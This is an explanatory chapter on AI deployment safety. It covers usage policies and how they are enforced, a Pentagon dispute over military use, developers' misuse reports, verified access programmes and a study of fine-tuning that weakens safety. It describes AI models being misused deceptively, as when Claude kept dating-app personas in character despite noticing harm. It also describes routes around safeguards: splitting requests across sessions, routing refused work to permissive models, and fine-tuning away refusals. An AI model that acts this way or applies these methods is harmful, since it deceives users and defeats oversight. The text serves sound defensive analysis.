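The company should write the system prompt as carefully as any other safety document. It should include how old the users are, how it checked who they are, whether a person reads each answer, and what happens to the answer next. It should also state anything it hasn't checked. Someone should be responsible for changing the prompt on the day the hospital opens the tool to patients.

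## Set a usage policy and find out whether it is obeyed

A model specification describes how the model should behave, while a usage policy describes how people may use it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the company's contract with each user, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* do the same for business customers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, contrasts this with a model card, whose list of out-of-scope uses is not binding. If the homework company breaks the usage policy, it breaches its contract, and the developer can cut off its access.

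Usage policies mostly define intended use by exclusion. The developer lists prohibited uses, and nearly every other lawful use counts as acceptable. This suits a general-purpose model, but it also allows uses that nobody thought to forbid, even if nobody has tested the model for them.

Developers also use the list to guide technical work. Klyman quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes removing some erotic material from the training data because the usage policy banned it, and training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 mistakenly refused harmless requests as violations. Klyman warns that when few policies restrict a use, developers put less effort into making models refuse it and have less data for building filters against it.

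### What 30 developers forbade in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released their main model's weights, and found 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 developers banned illegal content. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment. Privacy violations, discrimination and child abuse material each appeared in 21 policies. Only nine developers banned political content such as campaigning, eight restricted medical advice, seven banned weapons content and four banned content that promotes eating disorders.

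These counts reflect how the policies are worded more than what they allow. The nine developers that didn't mention child abuse material still banned it, because it is illegal. A missing rule matters more when the content is legal, as with most campaign leaflets.

Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the shortest, with six. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 restrictions and other developers averaged 20, although open-weight developers have the least power to enforce theirs. Klyman suggests that a developer may have less to lose from a ban it can't enforce. Many open-weight developers also reuse standard licences with long lists, and the average leaves out those with no policy, such as xAI for Grok-1.

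The survey found little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that contributed to a set of transparency reports, ten disclosed some general details of their enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. An outsider couldn't tell from this whether Google had found no violations or had not looked for them.

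### How the rules differ now

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. For an open-weight developer, the table uses the terms Klyman reported for Meta's Llama models in 2024, which may have changed since.

| Use | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | Meta's Llama, 2024 |
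|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed if it isn't deceptive | Banned | No specific ban |
| Sexual content about adults | Explicit content banned | Bans on sexual violence and content without consent | Bans on prostitution and sexual violence |
| Training other models on the outputs | Only with permission | Banned for models meant to replace OpenAI's, unless a contract allows it | Banned for Llama 2, allowed from Llama 3.1 |
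| Developing weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, a volunteer writing an honest leaflet for a candidate may use Claude but not ChatGPT, although the leaflet is equally safe either way. In 2024, Klyman counted Anthropic among the developers that banned political content, so Anthropic's rule has since become narrower. Because policies change, a safety claim that cites one should give its date.

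The clinic in Lisbon would have different duties under the two 2026 policies when it uses the dosing helper. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommended dose before anyone relies on it, and requires the clinic to tell the patient that AI helped to produce it. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes medical actions and a licensed professional's involvement in advice that needs a licence, but its usage policy has no rule about telling the patient. The nurse can meet the review requirement. Patients never see the helper, so somebody at the clinic would have to give them the notice Anthropic requires. Neither developer can see whether the nurse considers each dose or just clicks "accept".

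### From a flagged conversation to an appeal

OpenAI used to ask its customers about their intended use in advance. According to the changelog in its usage policies, companies had to register their applications until 9 November 2022, and they also had to wait for approval until about two weeks before that date. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations, which lets it see what customers actually do, as far as the text reveals it, rather than what they plan to do. It now requires prior approval for a few cases, including national security work and services that give other people direct access to its models.

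To detect violations, the developer's filters need access to the prompts and answers, and sometimes to patterns across many accounts. Violations are rare, so even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 10 million daily conversations break the policy. A filter that catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everything else will flag 950 violations and about 50,000 innocent conversations. Fewer than 2 in 100 flags are correct, so a developer that banned every flagged account would mostly ban innocent customers.

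A slower second filter could reduce the flags to a number that human reviewers can manage. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones, reviewers receive 855 violations and about 1,000 false alarms. The two filters together miss 145 violations.

People who check whether users obey the policy need to know the circumstances of a request as well as its text. Anthropic lets people look for security flaws in a computer system if its owner has authorised them. A hired tester and a criminal can type the same requests, and the authorisation is usually a letter that Anthropic never sees. This is one reason developers offer verified access, which gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic also notes that its filters can block an output even if the user hasn't broken the policy.

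Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It forbids banned users to come back through another account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them, and a new email address and payment card may be enough to prevent that.

Users who appeal need to know what they allegedly did, and the reviewer needs the original conversation. OpenAI lets users appeal and promises to correct its mistakes. If the company has already deleted the conversation, perhaps for good privacy reasons, it will struggle to find out whether it was wrong.

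### Where monitoring stops

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. An automatic filter can still check each message as it passes, but the developer can't go back to investigate a pattern that took weeks to emerge. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, so the developer may know least about some of the most sensitive uses.

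When a company builds a product on the model, the developer may see the company's account but not the product's individual users. If one pupil misuses the homework tutor, the developer may be unable to tell which one, and suspending the account would cut off the whole school. The developer then has to rely on the tutor company to find the pupil.

A reseller adds another layer between the developer and the user. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. To the developer, such a service can look like one very busy customer. OpenAI requires access services to get approval, which helps with those that apply, but a dishonest reseller has little reason to apply.

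Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services offer models from several developers and have their own usage policies. In 2024, Anthropic's policy matched each of the other developers' policies on Amazon's platform in fewer than 60 per cent of Klyman's categories. Amazon would have needed different filters for different models to enforce all of these policies. Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built such filters.

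Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer usually can't see how the model is used. The licence still formally applies, but Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which makes some licences hard to enforce in court. Some licences also don't require the first user to bind later users to the restrictions.

### Measure how well enforcement works

A developer can test its monitoring by planting violations. It could run 200 conversations that break its usage policy through its own app, 200 through a business account and 200 through a cloud platform, then measure how many its filters flagged and how long reviewers took to act. If it catches 180 in the app and 20 on the cloud platform, a safety case for the cloud version shouldn't rely on the app's detection rate.

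The developer should also have reviewers read a random sample of conversations that no filter flagged. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers find no violations in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. With 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 violations a day.

Outsiders need permission for such tests. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to get around its safeguards without prior authorisation. These rules make it easier to act against attackers who pose as researchers, but they also deter real researchers from checking whether enforcement works. According to Klyman, none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. A deployer can at least ask the developer which routes it monitors, how many accounts it suspended last year and how many appeals succeeded.

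A usage policy has some effect even if nobody monitors compliance. Klyman expects most companies to obey licence terms because their lawyers dislike risk. A policy also shows honest users where the limits are, gives the developer grounds to ban an account, and can help decide who pays if somebody sues. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires users to cover claims that others bring against Meta over their use of the model. But such terms can place responsibility on people who can't bear it, such as a suicidal user who asks a chatbot about methods.

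A broad ban can also rule out harmless uses. The Llama 2 licence banned activities that risk death or injury, and its examples included operating "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. Klyman points out that a robotics company might have broken the licence by using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands.

### Who decides how an army uses a model

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The military had used the model since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

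Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

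President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It supported all lawful national security uses except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and to its knowledge neither exception had affected a single government mission. It argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It considers mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

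The government argued that a supplier should not control military operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs "full access" to models in its sensitive systems, MeriTalk reported. AFPI, a policy group that filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" and wanted publicly accountable officials to set the terms of war.

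Anthropic's two exceptions need different defences. The weapons exception is partly an engineering claim, like Mercedes-Benz's 40-mile-per-hour limit for Drive Pilot. A model can be unreliable at a lawful use, and the developer knows things about the model that its customer doesn't. However, the military can run its own tests and knows more about its operations. Anthropic objected to the surveillance use because it considered it wrong, whether or not Claude would do it well. The argument for leaving the decision to accountable officials is stronger for surveillance, although much surveillance law was written before software could read millions of people's messages.

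The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and called the record justifying the government's actions "slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

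On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A contract clause can't shut down a model by itself, but a trained refusal or a developer that cuts off access could. Anthropic said its exceptions had not affected any mission, but that doesn't rule out a shutdown during a future one.

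Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

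Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Other suppliers may set limits too. OpenAI's current policy requires approval for national security uses, human judgement over the use of force, and compliance with its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance.

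### The strike on a school in Minab

The war in Iran showed that a developer may know little about a use it has permitted. The war began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, reportedly ran Claude at the time and helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

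Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

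Even if Claude did help to choose the target, the military's use may not have fallen under either of Anthropic's two exceptions. A weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each strike, and choosing a target in Iran doesn't involve surveillance of Americans. An outsider couldn't have worked out the military's terms from Anthropic's public policy, because the current version bans operating software for weapons targeting but lets Anthropic agree different terms with some government customers. Those contracts are hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on military records about four AI developers that The Intercept had to sue to get.

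A developer that wants to know how a military customer uses its model needs more than a list of banned uses. The contract could require the customer to log the model's inputs and outputs, and to let an inspector with security clearance read the logs after a strike that kills civilians. The inspector could then report whether the model had suggested the target and whether anyone had checked it, without publishing the intelligence behind the strike.

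## Read misuse reports for uses nobody planned

Few customers negotiate their uses with a developer as the Pentagon did. Developers usually learn what the rest do with a model only by investigating an account, and they publish some of these investigations as misuse reports. The reports are useful to anyone making a safety claim because they describe uses that people attempted, many of which a tester would not have thought of.

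### How developers compile the reports

An investigation starts with a lead, such as a request that a filter has blocked or a tip from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a tip from WhatsApp. Investigators read the account's conversations, look for linked accounts and try to work out who runs them. They then ban the accounts and decide which cases to publish.

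Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases and warns that they aren't typical, so the report's six cases about conventional weapons and five about biology don't show that weapons misuse is more common than biological misuse. A single case is enough to refute a claim that nobody would use a model that way. To learn how often people do, a reader would need to know how many accounts the developer checked and how many cases it missed.

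A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI found a Chinese operation against government critics through a single ChatGPT account. The operation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, and it used Chinese models running locally as well. In Mali, according to Anthropic, one Claude subscriber built much of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the subscriber ended Claude's help with the design but didn't affect the platform.

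An absence of cases in a misuse report is hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying by a rival developer, Anthropic's report lists no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have worked, or the misuse may have gone undetected. Some attackers clearly moved to models with weaker safeguards, which reduces the number of cases recorded for Fable but doesn't prevent the harm.

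Outsiders usually can't check these reports, because only the developer has the conversations. Anthropic also has its own interests in this report, in which it accuses competitors of fraud and recommends a kind of access programme that it runs. Those interests don't justify dismissing the cases, but the facts about what users typed deserve more trust than the conclusions about motives or policy.

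### A dating app with an ordinary system prompt

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users who had used up their quota had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

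The studio also recruited about one real person for every three AI personas. These workers made the live video calls that Claude couldn't, which reassured users who had become suspicious. Other developers' models edited photographs and suggested replies for the workers, so no single developer saw the whole scheme.

The system prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion product. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. The prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but an honest role-play app might also tell a model to stay in character, because its users know they are talking to software. The studio differed in what it had told its users, and that information was in the app's advertising, not in the prompt.

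The missing context excuses only some of the answers. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

This product would probably have passed a test of single conversations. To catch it, a developer has to compare accounts and look for patterns, such as thousands of personas with similar instructions. App stores could see the advertising and the payments, but the studio had prepared for them with a part of the app that became active only during a store's review.

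### Five biology cases

The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists. Their research was dual-use, meaning it could contribute to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries.

| Work | How the user reached Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application to alter a virus, for work at a military institute | A platform for dozens of researchers that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Blocked the requests |
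| Planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus | A private email service and a hidden location | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Funding application to study how a family of viruses evades immunity | A reseller's account with more than a dozen customers | Allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on venoms, with a medical aim | From a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Mostly allowed it |
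| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | From a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Mostly allowed it |

The safeguards did best in the first two cases. The researcher in the second exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judges that the older models gave mainly clerical help. In the first case, the filter blocked every request related to the application, and Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The platform's operator returned within days and rerouted the platform's biology questions to more permissive models from other developers. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the job as reducing excessive refusals.

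The third application proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene, so the filter let it through. But knowing what a gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its effect. In the last two cases, the filter worked as Anthropic had designed it, so any failure was in the threat model. The filter was meant to stop novices much like the attacker in the trial by Hong and colleagues from making known weapons, but these users were experts working on new compounds.

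Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields, "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", so a filter can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. Even an honest answer from the user might not help. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

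Investigators did have evidence beyond the requests, including randomly generated email addresses and, in the toxin case, an instruction to keep progress reports vague about which agents the work involved. Some of this evidence is weak, though, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, a violation it could establish without deciding whether the research was dangerous.

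Anthropic reports finding about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A filter that blocked everyone at those institutions would therefore mostly block harmless work.

### Harmful projects made of ordinary requests

Some users hide a harmful purpose by splitting up the work. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building fake login pages and spying software. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to get around European export controls with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists that each looked mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests to translate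 texts, modify code or create a website in a "gray zone", where the same prompt can be innocent or abusive depending on context.

Propagandists can use a model for their office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

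The operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have done much of the centre's published research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). ChatGPT did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

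A red team hired to test whether ChatGPT writes propaganda would have missed the operators' main use of it, which was writing reports on their campaign. The operators could have kept doing this even if the model had refused all propaganda. Such reports, like phishing emails, are hard to refuse without also refusing legitimate requests. The reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the campaign, but they are poor evidence of its success because the operators were writing for a boss and had a reason to exaggerate.

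### What 832 banned accounts can show

A large set of cases can reveal patterns that a few notable ones can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who used Claude a lot, compared with people who made one or two bad requests.

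Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

Better detection could produce the same rise by itself. Suppose that in each half of the year, 400 higher-risk and 600 lower-risk attackers use the model. In the first half, the developer catches 80 higher-risk and 160 lower-risk attackers, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then improves its methods and, in the second half, catches 200 higher-risk attackers and again 160 lower-risk ones. The higher-risk share of banned accounts rises to 56 per cent, although the attackers haven't changed.

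Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that users asked for more help working inside networks they had already entered and less help preparing malicious software. This shift fits their view that attackers are changing, but the study can't rule out that the filter became better at spotting work inside networks, which would give a similar result.

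Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in it. The number of techniques a user tried was about as weak a guide. Whether users worked through the chat app, a direct connection to the model or a coding agent made no detectable difference.

The group behind a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 received the highest possible score, 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk users tried more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. They base this interpretation on one campaign and did not measure the pattern across all 832 accounts, and ATT&CK has no category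 for this kind of automation. But it fits Gringras's finding that the software around a model can change its behaviour. A test that only counted the techniques a model can help with would have missed what made this group dangerous.

### Sort the cases by what changed

The four kinds of repurposing help show which part of a safety claim each case would have broken. Some cases belong in more than one row.

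| What changed | Examples | What a test of the original product would miss |
|---|---|---|
| User or purpose | The Russian campaign's internal reports; the venom and toxin research | Harm that comes from what people do with an ordinary answer |
| Configuration | The dating apps' system prompt; the espionage group's attack software | Deception or automation that the new setup adds |
| Weights | Rival developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers | Whether the new model refuses anything |
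| Controller | The reseller's account; attackers using stolen accounts | Who is really using the model |

No case in Anthropic's report fits the weights row exactly, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights and users couldn't have changed them. The closest cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. A report like this wouldn't include someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model on their own computer.

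A customer can also get a different model from the one they chose. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and the customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's own Kimi model. A company that had tested Kimi would have named the wrong model as M in its safety claim.

A deployer can test its own product for the equivalent of these cases. For the homework tutor, a tester could split a dangerous request into ten harmless-looking questions and ask them on ten different days, as the Iranian user did. The company could also check whether it would notice if a pupil rented out a school account and forty strangers started using it.

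### How verified access works

Verified access is one answer to requests that don't reveal who is asking or why. Anthropic thinks it is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. So far, the most detailed public rules for verified access are for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes its pilot with the GPT-5.3-Codex model as "an identity and trust-based framework". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the pilot launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and that OpenAI added more tiers in April. At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies now have several tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*,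 updated in October 2026, and on the rules OpenAI publishes for its programme, now called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
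| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised cyber models |

Individuals prove their identity to Anthropic by showing a passport or another physical photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work to establish their purpose, and the higher tiers require evidence. For example, a testing firm can show an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so Anthropic knows who promised to get the approval even if it doesn't see it.

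Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in all three tiers. It also normally requires approved users to let it keep their conversations so it can look for misuse. OpenAI leaves the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them, and forbids customers from passing them on through their own products.

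Biology programmes are more selective. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists checks on identity and affiliation, and requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes Anthropic's equivalent as invite-only. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology, because it passed dual-use requests to a weaker model. An August 2026 update reduced these handovers by about 85 per cent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, but mainly for everyday questions.

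Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for access, 100 of them are attackers, and a check approves 95 per cent of honest applicants and 5 per cent of attackers. It lets in 9,405 honest people and 5 attackers. By the earlier rule for refusals, unlocking a capability for all 10,000 is worthwhile only if the extra harm per attacker is less than 99 times the benefit per honest user. For the approved group, that limit rises to 1,881 times. The check therefore makes it reasonable to unlock much riskier capabilities, but it refuses 495 honest people, and the 5 approved attackers can do more damage than if nobody had access.

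The calculation assumes that attackers look different from honest applicants. Anthropic's biology cases cast doubt on this, because the users were real scientists, some of them at credible institutions, and their research may well have fitted their employers' missions. Checking their passports would have confirmed who they were, but not what a government might do with their results. Verification does help the developer identify the responsible institution and follow a long project more easily, and it gives the user something to lose. But somebody has to decide which institutions to trust, and that is partly a political decision.

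### Objections to verified access

Verification excludes some people with good reasons to apply. A self-employed penetration tester, whose job is to attack systems with their owners' permission, can't apply for either company's red-team tier. A small testing firm without the usual credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, though the company admits its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

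Developers can reply that most defenders don't need special access. Anthropic lets anyone use its ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. It also accepts individuals for Defense Access and aims to answer those applications within two days. This is a good reply for a company's security team, but it doesn't help a self-employed tester or a scientist with a harmless project in a country the developer doesn't serve.

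Privacy is a second concern. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Anthropic decides how to use identity data and how long to keep it, while another company, Persona, processes it. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reports that Anthropic also promises to use the data only to confirm identity and not to train models on people's faces. These promises limit what Anthropic does with the data, but someone could still steal it.

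The stored conversations may be even more sensitive than the passports. For example, a record of a bank's security test shows the bank's weaknesses. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention for their internal work, and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. However, the platform in the first biology case used a service without data retention to hide what its customers were doing. Such exemptions therefore make most sense for organisations the developer has checked thoroughly.

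Verified access also gives a few companies a great deal of power over who may use some of the best tools for finding security flaws. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Together with the US government, it reviews every application for its top tier. A European grid operator might reasonably worry about depending on both the company and the government, especially after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

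Somebody has to make these decisions if the capability is too dangerous to release to everyone. Published criteria are fairer than private invitations, and OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Developers could also give rejected applicants reasons, let them appeal to an outside body and publish approval rates by country and type of organisation. These measures would make favouritism easier to spot, though developers would keep their power.

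The hardest objection to answer is that approved accounts can end up with other people. Criminals already steal and resell access to AI models, often by finding API keys, the secret codes that connect a customer's software to a model. Anthropic describes one person who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks with other companies, then took over the verified sessions. An account with fewer safeguards would be worth even more to such people.

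Developers can make an approved account harder to pass on. For Defense Access, Anthropic accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and will stop accepting keys altogether from 15 December 2026. Applicants for its higher tiers must confirm that they use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and that they run background checks on staff. OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved network addresses. These measures work well against outsiders who find a lost key but less well against an approved employee who runs requests for a friend, so developers still have to monitor approved users' activity.

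A developer can also test its own checks. It could hire people to submit 200 false applications, some with real passports lent by volunteers, and have approved customers try to share ten accounts with outsiders. It could then replace the invented 5 per cent in the calculation above with the share of false applications that succeed, and measure how long an outsider can use a shared account before anybody notices.

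## Test again after fine-tuning

Identity checks can stop some users who have something to hide, but they don't prevent a customer with an honest purpose from accidentally making a model less safe through fine-tuning. Suppose the homework company fine-tunes its model on 3,000 marked chemistry answers so that it explains things the way the school's teachers do. None of the answers is dangerous, and the company has no reason to expect that the model will now help a pupil write malware. But the training changes weights that the model also uses when it refuses requests, and the developer ran its safety tests on the old weights.

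### The first tests, in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two developers' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

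They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets, going through each one once, and repeated the test. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct is for training models to talk about pictures, so the researchers used it only with Llama-2, which they had connected to an image reader.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
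|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. Most answers still avoided the worst score after fine-tuning on these datasets, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst score on 88.8 per cent of its answers after training on ten deliberately harmful examples. But nobody had tried to weaken the models with Alpaca, and a company that used it would have had no warning that it made them less safe.

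Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a company that rechecked only weapons questions could have missed much of the damage. Larger changes to the weights at each step and smaller batches of examples generally weakened the safety training more. Qi and colleagues describe a company much like the tutor's, which builds a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original safety training to survive.

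### Newer models and 100 examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers used the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had collected and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

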